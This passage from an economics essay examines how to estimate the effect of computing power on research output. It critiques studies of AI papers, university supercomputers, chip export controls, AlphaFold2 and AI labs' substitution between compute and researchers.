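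Real selection is surely milder. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, compared accepted and rejected papers at one of the few AI conferences that publish both. Rejected papers used somewhat less computing power on average, but the two distributions were very similar. Neither group includes projects that nobody submitted. Besiroglu and colleagues worry more about a bias in the other direction, since teams that report their compute may be those that used a lot of it and used it well.

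The compute figures cover only final training runs, leaving out trial runs and abandoned ideas. Final runs used an estimated tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The omission doesn't bias the estimated elasticity if final runs take the same fraction of compute in every project. But suppose a project with a final run ten times as large uses only five times as much compute in total, because many trials at that size would be too expensive. An elasticity of 0.15 for final training compute would then correspond to 0.21 for all research compute. Besiroglu and colleagues don't know whether large projects spend proportionally more or less compute on trials.

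The human capital index may also contain some of the effect of compute. Grants pay for computers as well as people, and if well-equipped groups attract more citations, a network trained to predict citations will give weight to signs of good equipment. That would make b too high and a too low. But the regressions have no laboratory effects, so a company with unusually good software and many chips makes compute look more productive than it is.

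The biases run in both directions, and nobody has measured most of them. The figure of about 0.15 describes how closely final training compute was associated with benchmark gains among published vision models. It can be treated as the effect of research compute on new knowledge only if longer training has little direct benefit, which is doubtful. Besiroglu and colleagues nevertheless used it to forecast US economic growth.

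### Language papers, universities and companies

A newer and larger comparison measures output by citations. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. For each paper, they multiplied the number of graphics processors (GPUs) reported by their peak speed. Their citation models cover 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, compare papers from the same conference and year, and control for topic and team size.

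Ten times as much hardware was associated with 18.8% more citations in a model of the logarithm of one plus the citation count, and with 61.2% more in a model of the average count. The corresponding elasticities are about 0.07 and 0.21. A few highly cited papers contribute heavily to an average, so the gap suggests that hardware is more strongly associated with rare successes than with the citations of a typical paper.

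Chen and colleagues stress how weak the relationship between hardware and citations is, but a modest elasticity would produce much the same pattern. In each year, the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of all reported capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. On average, these papers had 21 to 36 times the hardware of the rest and 1.5 to 1.9 times the citations, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.11 to 0.21. Hardware also added less than one percentage point to the share of variation that their models explained, but this is a poor guide to the elasticity because citations vary enormously for reasons unrelated to computers.

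Their measure of compute is cruder than the one in the vision data. It records the largest set of GPUs a paper mentions, so an experiment that ran for an hour counts the same as one that ran for a month. In a different sample of 140 papers, Hao and colleagues asked the first authors how many GPUs they had used. The true number was higher than the published one for 46% of the papers, lower for 15% and the same for 39%. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper.

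University studies cover more years but have weaker designs. Smith and colleagues (2025) regressed the yearly publications of five American universities on the capacity of their central supercomputers and the salaries of the staff who run them. In the combined data, another 100 teraflops (100 trillion operations per second) was associated with 20 more papers a year, and another $100,000 in salaries with 137 more. If the salary relationship were causal, hiring computer staff would produce papers for about $730 each, which is implausible. A similar analysis of Purdue University, *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025), associates $100,000 of new computing power with $6.45 million more research spending.

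The likely explanation is that these universities were growing. Papers, grants, computers and support staff all increased together, and the combined regression has no university or year effects to remove this growth. When Smith and colleagues analysed each university separately, the gain from 100 teraflops ranged from 8 to 40 papers. They also assumed that each teraflop adds the same number of papers, so the implied elasticity rises with the size of the machine. For one university, it is about 0.33 at its recent capacity of 10,900 teraflops and about 0.01 at a hundredth of that.

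Results by department offer an informal check on causation. Apon and Ngo (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, found that universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. A causal effect is plausible in chemistry and physics, but few historians used supercomputers, so the history result suggests that owning one is partly a sign of a rich or well-run university. The differences between fields are also a reason not to estimate a single elasticity for all sectors.

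Other researchers compare changes over time at institutions that gained access to a computer with changes at institutions that did not. Wang, Huynh and Tang (2026), in *Powering Innovation*, found that universities with high-performance computing platforms became more efficient at producing research. Part of the improvement came from attracting and training top researchers, so the result includes a change in L and isn't the effect of compute alone. *The Impact of Computing Infrastructure Construction on Innovation in Manufacturing Enterprises* (2025) reports more and higher-quality innovation among Chinese manufacturers after the government opened national supercomputing centres. Companies that spent more on their own research benefited more.

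Both studies treat access as yes-or-no, so neither yields an elasticity without knowing how much more compute people used. A new centre that raised innovation by 10% would imply that the elasticity a is 0.14 if the centre had doubled the compute companies used for research, and 0.05 if it had increased that compute sevenfold. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a panel of AI companies with company effects, but it estimates how easily compute and researchers replace each other, not a.

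### A panel with a known answer

None of these studies can show how far its estimate is from the truth, because nobody knows the truth. An artificial panel makes the biases visible. Let the true elasticity be 0.15, and suppose the projects have equal numbers of researchers and the same existing knowledge. Their compute differs for two reasons. Some differences are chance, such as the date a machine arrived. Others arise because managers can see which research is promising and give it more compute, while the economist can't see this. In logarithms,

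log C = chance + promise

log output = 0.15 · log C + promise

The chance part has a variance of 1 and promise has a variance of 0.25. Promise raises log compute one for one, and it also raises log output one for one, apart from anything the extra compute achieves. A regression of output on compute then gives

0.15 + 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.35

This is more than twice the true value.

Now suppose that the compute records contain random errors with a variance of 0.5. Errors spread the recorded values out without changing output, so the fitted line becomes flatter:

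0.35 · 1.25/(1.25 + 0.5) = 0.25

The estimate has moved towards the truth, but only by accident. If the economist collected a second record of compute with independent errors of the same size and averaged the two, the error variance would fall to 0.25 and the estimate would rise to 0.29. Better data would make the answer worse. An improvement in the compute figures is therefore no guarantee of a better elasticity while promise remains uncontrolled. (An instrument that isolates the chance part would recover 0.15.)

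Sector effects remove permanent differences in how promising sectors are. But they also remove every permanent difference in compute, which is often most of the useful variation, and leave the year-to-year errors in place. Suppose 80% of the chance variation in compute is permanent and the recording errors are new each year. The result then depends on whether differences in promise are also permanent.

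| Regression | Estimated a (true value 0.15) |
|---|---|
| Compute recorded exactly, no sector effects | 0.35 |
| Compute recorded with error, no sector effects | 0.25 |
| Compute recorded with error, sector effects, promise permanent | 0.04 |
| Compute recorded with error, sector effects, promise changing each year | 0.33 |

If promise is permanent, the sector effects remove all the upward bias, but they leave true compute with a variance of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the errors. The estimate falls to 0.15 · 0.2/0.7 = 0.04, and an economist might conclude that compute hardly matters. If promise changes every year, the sector effects remove none of it and discard most of the chance variation in compute. The estimate rises to 0.33, even though the errors are as large as before.

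Permanent errors do not bias such a regression, because the sector effect absorbs them. Comparing longer intervals reduces the bias from errors that change from year to year. Sectors usually drift apart in compute, so the true differences accumulate while the recording errors do not. If a sector's compute drifts from the average with a variance of 0.1 a year and each record has an error variance of 0.1, one-year changes recover only a third of the true elasticity, whereas five-year changes recover 71%. However, longer intervals leave fewer observations and more time for promise to change.

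### Control functions

Economists who study company productivity have a similar problem. A manager who expects a factory to do well hires people and buys machines, so a regression attributes some of the effect of the factory's good prospects to those inputs. In the early 1990s, Olley and Pakes proposed a solution, called a control function, that uses the company's investment to infer what the manager knew. *From centrality to productivity* (2026), a study of companies in innovation networks, applies this method to a production function with capital and employees as inputs.

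To apply this method to research, suppose a laboratory's order for new chips depends on the compute it already has and on how promising its work is. If more promising work always leads to a larger order, then two laboratories with the same existing compute and the same order must have equally promising work. The economist can therefore control for promise by adding a flexible function of existing compute and new orders to the regression.

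That gives an estimate of b but not yet of a, because existing compute appears both as a separate term and inside the function. Distinguishing the two effects requires an assumption about timing. This year's promise is the part that was predictable last year plus a surprise. If the laboratory ordered this year's compute last year, that amount can't depend on the surprise. The economist therefore chooses the value of a that makes the estimated surprises unrelated to existing compute.

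The assumptions suit some sectors better than others. A weather agency plans a new supercomputer years ahead, so its compute can't respond quickly to a surprise. An AI company can move chips between projects within days and rent more from a cloud company, which violates the timing assumption. The method also requires promise to be the only unobserved reason for a large order, but orders depend on whether the manufacturer is rationing chips, whether a grant came through, and how enthusiastic investors are. Laboratories that order nothing are another problem, because a zero order can reflect many levels of promise.

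The control function would fail in the artificial panel for this reason. The chance part of compute has four times the variance of promise, so if orders follow the same pattern, a large order mostly reflects good luck with supplies. To work out how promising the research was, the economist would need a separate record of supplies, such as delivery dates or local chip prices.

### When one sector's compute helps another

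All these regressions assume that one unit's compute doesn't affect another unit's output within the same period. Besiroglu and colleagues assume that each advance reaches every research group by the next period, which is reasonable for a field that publishes its papers and code. The year effects then absorb the shared knowledge. If some groups keep secrets, Besiroglu and colleagues expect the regression to count the resulting advantage as human capital. But groups with valuable secrets may also have the biggest computers, and then the estimate of a would include some of that advantage.

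Faster spillovers distort the estimate directly. Suppose 1% more compute in a sector raises its output by 0.15%, and 1% more compute in all other sectors raises it by 0.05%, because methods spread. If compute rose by 1% everywhere, output would rise by 0.20%. A panel with year effects can't recover this total effect, because it measures only how each sector's output changes relative to the others. With two sectors, the estimate would be 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, since the sector without new compute also benefits. With eleven equal sectors, each of the others would gain only 0.005%, so the estimate would be 0.145, close to the direct effect of 0.15 but well below the total of 0.20.

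The bias changes direction when spillovers go mainly to sectors that are buying computers themselves. Protein folding researchers adopted neural networks from AI research while their own computing power was growing. A panel regression would attribute some of the ideas that came from AI to protein folding's own computers. One remedy is to add the compute of neighbouring sectors to the regression, weighted by how often each sector cites the others. The estimate then depends on whether citations track the movement of ideas. Neighbouring sectors also often buy computers at the same time, so the effects of a sector's own compute and its neighbours' compute may be hard to separate.

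Competition produces the opposite kind of spillover, in which one group's gain is another's loss. Chen and colleagues' study mainly measures a paper's percentile rank by citations among papers on the same topic from the same year, and ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points. If every team had ten times the hardware, the average rank would still be 50%. An individual team could therefore gain from more hardware even if the field as a whole would not. Using raw citation counts only partly solves this problem, because papers also compete for readers' limited attention.

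Grants work in much the same way. Ngo and Stealey and their co-authors compared universities' entries in the Top 500, a list of the world's fastest computers, with their federal funding and publications. University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* quotes their finding of "strong, but quickly depreciating returns". A contest for grants would produce this pattern, because a university's advantage disappears once its rivals buy equally fast machines. The elasticity from such a comparison could be a sound guide for one university's purchase but greatly overstate the effect of a national programme to buy supercomputers for every university.

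## Finding changes in compute that research success did not cause

Comparisons between projects, universities or sectors share a weakness: whoever had more compute may already have been doing better research. An instrument avoids this by using only the differences in compute that some outside event caused. The event has to meet two conditions. It must change the compute of some researchers more than that of others. It must also have no other connection with research output, so it can't help or hurt research directly, and it can't fall mainly on people whose work was more promising anyway. The estimate is then

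a = difference in log output / difference in log compute

where both differences are between researchers whom the event affected and researchers whom it did not.

In the artificial panel, the true elasticity is 0.15, but a regression on noisy compute records gives 0.25. Suppose a shipping problem delays the machines of a random half of the projects. Log compute is then 0.8 higher on average in the other half, which means about 2.2 times as much compute. Because the delays are unrelated to both promise and recording errors, these are the same on average in the two halves. Average log output therefore differs by 0.15 · 0.8 = 0.12, and dividing this by 0.8 gives the true elasticity of 0.15.

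The instrument's estimate is much less precise than the ordinary regression's because it uses only a small part of the variation in compute. With 100 projects, its 95% interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.40. The ordinary regression's interval would be narrower, from 0.18 to 0.32, but it would exclude the true value. With 1,000 projects, the instrument's interval would narrow to between 0.07 and 0.23.

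Small violations of the second condition matter more when the event changes compute only slightly. If the projects with on-time deliveries also had log output 0.04 higher for some unrelated reason, the estimate would be 0.16/0.8 = 0.20. If the delay had changed log compute by only 0.2, the same 0.04 difference would make the estimate 0.07/0.2 = 0.35.

### Falling prices

No research team caused the worldwide fall in computing prices, but year effects absorb it. Economists would therefore normally multiply the price fall by each sector's earlier reliance on computing, such as the share of its research budget spent on computers in 2000. They would expect cheaper chips to help computing-heavy sectors more.

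This instrument may fail the first condition even though it changed compute so much. In the standard knowledge production function, a laboratory spends a fixed share of its budget on compute. When the price halves, a chemistry department that spends 4% of its budget on compute and an AI company that spends 60% can both buy twice as many operations. The year effects remove this shared increase. If the department's elasticity is 0.05 and the company's is 0.5, their output rises by 4% and 41%. The economist would then divide a large difference in output growth between them by almost no difference in compute growth.

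When the price of computing falls, research becomes much cheaper for an AI company that relies heavily on computing, but hardly any cheaper for a department that relies on it little. If funders respond to this difference, the company may attract a larger budget. It would spend part of that budget on researchers, who also raise output.

A better version would use different prices for different hardware. If prices fell faster for graphics processors than for ordinary processors, fields whose programs already ran on graphics processors would gain more compute. The second condition is then the problem, because neural networks also spread through many of those fields and would have improved their research anyway. A steady fall in prices makes this hard to check, because the instrument is then a straight line that rises faster in some sectors than in others, and it would also track anything else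 that made those sectors grow faster.

The panel study of AI companies used changes in the relative prices of compute and researchers to test how easily one can replace the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive.

### The memory shortage of 2026

A sudden rise in prices would be more useful than a steady fall. But the rise in memory prices that Carollo and colleagues report clearly fails the second condition for AI research. Success in AI research led companies to order more chips, which raised prices, so compute and prices rose together.

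Weather forecasters and chemists did not cause the shortage, but its effect on them may be too small to measure. Suppose a laboratory replaces 30% of its computing power each year, and higher prices give it 20% fewer operations for its money. It ends the year with about 6% less compute than it had planned. At an elasticity of 0.15, it loses 0.9% of its output, which would be too little to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. The same AI boom also gave these scientists new AI tools. If computing-heavy laboratories adopted the tools faster, their output would have risen while their compute fell short of their plans, and the estimated elasticity could be negative.

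Biomedical research offers a model for a better comparison. In 1989, a fire at the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest mouse breeding facility, killed about 400,000 mice. In *Fire and Mice*, Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler (2020) studied how the resulting shortage affected science. They could trace the shortage to particular strains of mice and to the scientists who depended on them. A similar study of compute could compare laboratories in the same field whose machines were due for replacement just before and just after memory prices rose. Both groups would have had the same AI tools, and which group paid more would have depended on the age of their machines.

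### Chip export controls

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which developed after 2019, may have changed compute by much more. An economist could compare Chinese AI laboratories with foreign ones, or Chinese research fields that need the restricted chips with those that use ordinary processors.

Sources disagree about how much compute the controls removed. The advocacy think tank FDD (2025) argues that Chinese companies have to rely on chips that deliver far less compute, so they need more chips and more power to reach the same performance. According to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which draws mainly on the case of Tencent, major Chinese companies were still obtaining restricted chips and had also trained leading models on weaker chips that the controls did not cover, with the help of better software. The rules also changed in December 2025, when the US approved sales of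 Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to the newsletter article *Where Are They Now*.

Hidden chips would bias the estimate downwards. Suppose the controls cut a laboratory's compute by 20%, but its records leave out smuggled chips and show a fall of 50%. If the true elasticity is 0.15, output would fall by 3.3%, and the economist would estimate an elasticity of 0.05. The instrument removed the error in the artificial panel, but it can't do so here because laboratories hide the chips in response to the controls.

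The second condition is also doubtful. A company short of chips has a strong reason to look for algorithms that need less compute. If the economist measured output by algorithmic efficiency, the controls could appear to have helped research. Other American policies affected Chinese research in the same period. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the China Initiative of 2018, which complicated procedures and reduced funding for collaboration between the two countries. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and found that the initiative reduced the yearly citations of affected researchers by 6%.

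The initiative's effect is large compared with the likely effect of losing chips. At an elasticity of 0.15, a laboratory that lost half its compute would lose 10% of its output. If it lost another 6% because of the initiative and an economist attributed both losses to the chips, the estimated elasticity would be 0.24.

### New supercomputers and computing time

A new supercomputer can multiply a university's computing power within weeks, so it easily meets the first condition. But universities that buy supercomputers are often growing or have just won a large grant.

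The Top 500 comparison that found quickly depreciating returns comes from Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010), in *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*. For each of 193 universities, they related publications to grants from the National Science Foundation and to presence on the list in the same year and the two previous years. Because grants and publications affect each other, they used student enrolment as an instrument for grants, but they had no instrument for computing. Enrolment is a doubtful instrument even for grants, since a university with more students employs more professors, who publish with or without a grant.

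Apon and colleagues found that one more point on their measure of a university's Top 500 presence was associated with 60 more papers in the same year (95% interval 19 to 100), 13 more a year later and 63 fewer the year after that. Together, these figures imply that a university that gained a point and kept it would publish only about 10 more papers a year, though Apon and colleagues conclude that consistent investment is worthwhile. The result also can't be converted into an elasticity, because a university has to keep buying faster machines just to hold its place on the list.

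A computer's delivery date would be a better instrument than the decision to buy it, because among universities that have already ordered one, an unexpected delay has little to do with the quality of their research. Installation dates at weather agencies could serve a similar purpose because the agencies plan them years ahead, provided that the economist measures the agencies' output with the hardware held fixed.

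Computing centres that allocate time among academics could provide an even cleaner comparison. If a committee scores proposals and has time for only some of them, those just above the cutoff should be about as promising as those just below it, so the economist can compare what the two groups of applicants publish. Drawing lots among the acceptable proposals would be better still, because the second condition would then hold by design. Rejected applicants may find time on other machines, so the economist would need to know everyone's total compute, not just what the committee awarded.

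Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff for computing time would require little beyond keeping records, but many centres don't keep them. In the survey of 69 academic computing centres that Smith and colleagues cite, only 33 measured academic outcomes. The records should also count operations rather than processors. Hao and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an institution's number of GPUs and its number of papers, but a clearer one when they measured the total speed of its hardware. The comparison would show how borderline applicants respond to more compute, but the best projects, which would have won time in any case, might respond differently.

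### Bombs and laboratory fires

Economists have found convincing outside shocks to other kinds of research equipment. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of universities as shocks to German science. A 10% loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, with no lasting effect.

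These figures are in standard deviations, so they are not elasticities, but their ratio doesn't depend on the unit. Equipment mattered a quarter as much as people, which would give it 20% of the combined elasticity. Douglas and Verstyuk got the same 20% from the capital share of American research services. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the bombs destroyed buildings and instruments decades before universities had supercomputers, and the dismissed scientists may have been unusually good.

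Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2021), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment or materials that they had built up over years had a large and lasting fall in output. Those who lost generic equipment recovered quickly. Most compute is generic, and a laboratory that loses its computers can rent others. The loss of compute would therefore probably be too brief to reveal much about the elasticity, unless the disaster also destroyed data.

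These studies of disasters, shortages, export policy and supercomputers show that economists can find events that changed research inputs for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. None of them estimates the elasticity of research output with respect to compute.

### AlphaFold2

The release of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, looks at first like another such event. Determining a structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

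Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, measured what happened to experiments afterwards. They linked 530,495 proteins to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they have determined. AlphaFold2 predicted almost the whole length of some proteins with confidence, and hardly any of others. Mohnen and Gans tested whether deposits rose more after 2021 for proteins with a larger share predicted with confidence. Their regression had a constant for each protein and each year, and it let the number of deposits change after 2021 according to seven earlier characteristics, including the protein's length, its links to disease and how much scientists had already published about it.

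Total deposits rose by 41% for a fully predicted protein relative to one that AlphaFold2 couldn't predict, and further deposits for proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. Few proteins had no usable prediction, so it is safer to compare the best-predicted quarter with the worst-predicted quarter, which gives increases of 14% and 21%, respectively. First structures of new proteins fell by an estimated 31%, but a test with a false release date of 2016 also showed a fall, so part of the decline had begun before AlphaFold2.

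Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the overall rate of experimental structure determination hardly changed. This is compatible with the 41% gap between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins, because biologists could have created the gap by switching from one group to the other. The year effects would have removed any change common to both groups. Hill and Stein also found 15% to 40% more basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure, relative to proteins that had one, but no such increase in early drug research.

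Neither study can be used to estimate a, because there is no change in compute to divide by. DeepMind had already done the computing, and biologists looked up the results. The 41% would imply an elasticity of 0.15 if we counted AlphaFold2 as a tenfold increase in biologists' compute, and 0.05 if we counted it as a thousandfold increase. Using DeepMind's actual training compute would not solve the problem, because the same number of operations with older software would have produced much worse predictions. AlphaFold2 also depended on decades of experimental structures and on the people who designed it.

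In the knowledge production function, a published prediction is part of the knowledge stock A, so its effect on later experiments is closer to evidence about φ, the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. The same applies to other finished AI tools. A trial that gave some scientists a coding model would measure the value of that model, and would yield a compute elasticity only if the amount of compute also varied.

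### Experiments inside a laboratory

An AI company could create its own instrument by assigning compute to its teams at random, which *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes. The company could then estimate *a* directly for those teams, and it could estimate *b* the same way by randomizing the number of staff on each team.

The main obstacle is how much research output varies between teams. The table shows roughly how many teams an experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.15 at the 5% significance level, if half the teams got more compute. If log output has a standard deviation of 1, a team one standard deviation above the average produces 2.7 times as much as an average team.

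| Compute of the favoured teams, as a multiple of the others' | Teams needed if the standard deviation is 1 | Teams needed if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,900 | 730 |
| 5 | 540 | 135 |
| 10 | 260 | 66 |

Doubling some teams' compute would therefore be a poor experiment. A tenfold difference is more practical, especially if each team gets a large budget in some months and a small one in others, so that the analysis can compare the same team's output under both budgets.

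The company could run such an experiment without buying more chips. Suppose it kept its total compute the same but gave half its teams five times as much as the other half. If the teams were equally promising, the company's output would fall by about 4% at an elasticity of 0.15 and by about 6% at 0.6. The bigger drawback is probably that managers would have to stop sending chips to the projects they believed in. A company competing closely with others could find a few months of that hard to accept.

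The results would describe one company's teams over a short period. Teams in the same building also share discoveries, which would make the estimate too low. Small experiments don't show whether a discovery works in the largest training runs. Testing that requires enough compute for such a run, as *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out, and few organisations have that much.

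The cheaper version with AI agents would make the numbers in the table much easier to reach. A company could start thousands of agents on the same research problem from the same code, with different compute budgets, and keep them from seeing each other's work. But this would measure how much agents gain from compute, which might be more or less than people gain. For example, an agent that wastes experiments on poor ideas might need ten times the compute to find what a good researcher finds.

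### Asking managers and researchers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying research managers, which would be cheaper still. If a manager expected twice the compute to produce 10% more progress, the implied elasticity would be 0.14. If the manager expected 50% more, it would be 0.58. The survey should ask about progress over the next few months, because an answer about the next three years would include some of the long-run response.

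Managers know their projects well, but few of them have seen compute double while staffing stayed the same. They may also exaggerate if they think their answer will affect their next allocation of chips. Self-reports about AI tools show how much such estimates can vary. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while another survey, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's models, found about 4 times. The respondents and tools differed, so both figures could be right, but neither is easy to interpret.

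Interviews can at least show where compute matters. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers said compute for large experiments could be a bottleneck. They were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one, since some algorithms work only at large scale. A manager's answer might therefore depend on whether the extra compute came as one large cluster or many small ones, so the survey should specify which.

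Another approach is to ask what researchers would give up to get more of an input. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) develops this method for cases where nobody can observe output or input prices. In its simplest example, a producer makes α units of output from each unit of input and sells each unit of output at price p. An extra unit of input is then worth p · α to the producer, so the most the producer would pay for it reveals α.

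They applied a fuller version to a survey of professors at about 150 American institutions, who considered hypothetical trades between salary, research funding and administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for another dollar of research funding, and $68 for one less hour of administration. Within a major field, professors at the 90th percentile of productivity appeared to be about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. These results are based on the professors' own expectations and reflect what research is worth to their careers, so the 10 cents doesn't mean that a dollar of funding produces only 10 cents' worth of knowledge.

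The inputs in that survey were money and time, but the same questions could cover compute. Suppose a researcher would give up $300 for 1% more compute and $1,200 for 1% more staff time. The ratio of a to b is then 1 to 4. As with spending shares, estimating the value of a would require knowing the returns to scale.

The method is awkward to apply to compute because Bertolotti and colleagues assume that each additional unit of an input is harder to get than the last. This is realistic for grants, which take more and more time to win. But someone who can rent as many chips as they like for $2 an hour will never offer more than $2 for another hour, however productive they are. The questions would work only for people who face a queue or a fixed quota, such as academics who share a university cluster. Their elasticity may well be higher than that of a company with chips to spare.

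## Testing whether compute and researchers can replace each other

An academic who queues for a cluster and a company with chips to spare could have different compute elasticities even if their research works in exactly the same way. Extra chips add little when researchers already have more computing power than they can use, but may add a lot when researchers spend their days waiting for results. The standard knowledge production function doesn't allow for this, since its exponent a stays the same however much compute each researcher has. The exponent is constant only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is exactly 1. At any other value, the compute elasticity changes with the ratio of compute to researchers, so an estimate holds only for the ratio at which it was measured.

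### How the elasticity depends on the mix

Economists allow for other values with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. It combines the two inputs into research effort R, which then produces new knowledge:

R = [ω · C^ρ + (1 − ω) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

new knowledge per period = θ · A^φ · R^λ

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and λ is again the response to 1% more of every input. The compute elasticity is a = λ · S, where S is the percentage by which 1% more compute raises research effort:

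S = ω · C^ρ / [ω · C^ρ + (1 − ω) · L^ρ]

If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, S is also compute's share of its spending. S always equals ω when σ = 1, and otherwise changes with the ratio of compute to researchers. The table shows what happens to a laboratory that starts with S at 40% and gets more compute without hiring anyone.

| σ | S after ten times the compute | Research effort with 2 times the compute | With 10 times | With 100 times | With unlimited compute |
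|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24% | 1.29 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.32 | 2.5 | 6.3 | No limit |
| 2.5 | 73% | 1.37 | 3.7 | 25 | No limit |

At σ = 0.75, compute and researchers are complements, so adding compute alone can't raise research effort more than 4.6-fold. At σ = 2.5 they are substitutes, and computers do a growing share of the work as compute increases. If λ is 0.5, the compute elasticity starts at 0.20 in both cases. After the tenfold increase in compute, it falls to 0.12 at σ = 0.75 and rises to 0.36 at σ = 2.5.

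The elasticity does not change if a laboratory's staff and chips grow at the same rate, because it depends only on the ratio between them. Cunningham and colleagues collected growth rates of 3.3-fold a year for chips and two- to threefold a year for staff. At those rates, compute per employee would take between five and 24 years to rise tenfold.

The limit also applies in reverse, which is why σ comes up so often in arguments about AI that does AI research. If a company could run any number of AI researchers but had a fixed amount of compute for experiments, research effort could rise at most 16-fold at σ = 0.75 and 2.5-fold at σ = 0.5, starting from the same 40%. Above σ = 1, it could rise without limit.

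### Inferring σ from prices

A laboratory that minimises its costs gets the same amount of research from the last dollar it spends on each input. For the CES function, this condition becomes

log(C/L) = σ · log(p_L/p_C) + σ · log(ω/(1 − ω))

where p_L is a researcher's pay and p_C is the price of an operation. The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a straight line. It is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. Estimating it requires no measure of new knowledge at all.

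If a computing operation becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' pay, a laboratory with σ = 1 doubles its compute per researcher and splits its budget as before. With σ = 0.75, it buys only 1.7 times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of the budget shrinks. With σ = 2.5, it buys 5.7 times as much, and the share grows. A rising compute share while compute prices fall therefore looks like evidence of substitution, provided nothing else has changed how useful compute is.

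### Four AI laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu applied this equation to data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They asked whether AI systems that replaced researchers could keep accelerating AI progress without more chips. In their model, a σ below 1 rules this out unless φ is above 1, which they find implausible.

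The regression used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Pay data came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. The regression included a separate constant for each company but none for each year.

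The estimate was σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments instead of raw operations, and an experiment has to grow with the largest models. The number of experiments is

E = x · research compute / training compute

where x reflects how far researchers can learn from tests smaller than a full training run. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of C, the estimating equation gains one more term, the logarithm of training compute, with a coefficient of 1 − σ. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers without more experiments achieve nothing extra.

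The same history can imply that compute and researchers are substitutes or complements, depending on how we measure compute. Suppose operations become ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest run's size then costs ten times as much relative to pay as before. If the laboratory also spends a larger share of its budget on compute, this implies substitutes if we count operations, because their relative price fell, and complements if we count experiments, because their relative price rose.

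The estimate near zero is much weaker evidence than it looks, because of how Whitfill and Wu measured research compute. They had no yearly figures for it, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. The variable they wanted to explain was therefore

log(C/L) = log(training compute) − log 3 − log L

and training compute was also a control variable on the other side of the equation. The control accounts for the first term exactly, and only headcount is left. If headcount had been unrelated to relative prices once training compute was held fixed, the regression would have returned σ = 0 no matter how well researchers can really make do with fewer experiments. The high R² of 0.98 has the same origin. In a footnote, Whitfill and Wu concede that they are essentially assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, and that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

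The assumption also affects the estimate of 2.58. The one-third ratio of research compute to training compute came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown for the same year implies that experiments and other research used nine times as much compute as the final runs of released models, a ratio 27 times higher than the one assumed. A constant error of that size would not affect the estimate, since the regression's constant absorbs it, but a changing error would. If pay rose tenfold relative to the price of an operation, a σ of 2.58 would correspond to a 380-fold rise in compute per employee. If research compute had also shrunk tenfold relative to training compute, the true rise would be 38-fold and σ would be 1.58. If it had shrunk a hundredfold, σ would be 0.58.

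Some shrinkage is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If research compute grew only as fast as chips, at 3.3-fold a year, training compute would outgrow it by a factor of between 7 and 64 in ten years. However, that growth rate for chips may not apply to the earlier years.

The table shows how the results changed in Whitfill and Wu's other tests. The intervals use the larger of the standard errors they report.

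| Version | σ with operations | 95% interval | σ with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | 1.3 to 3.9 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 0.2 to 2.8 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | 1.8 to 3.5 | −0.13 |
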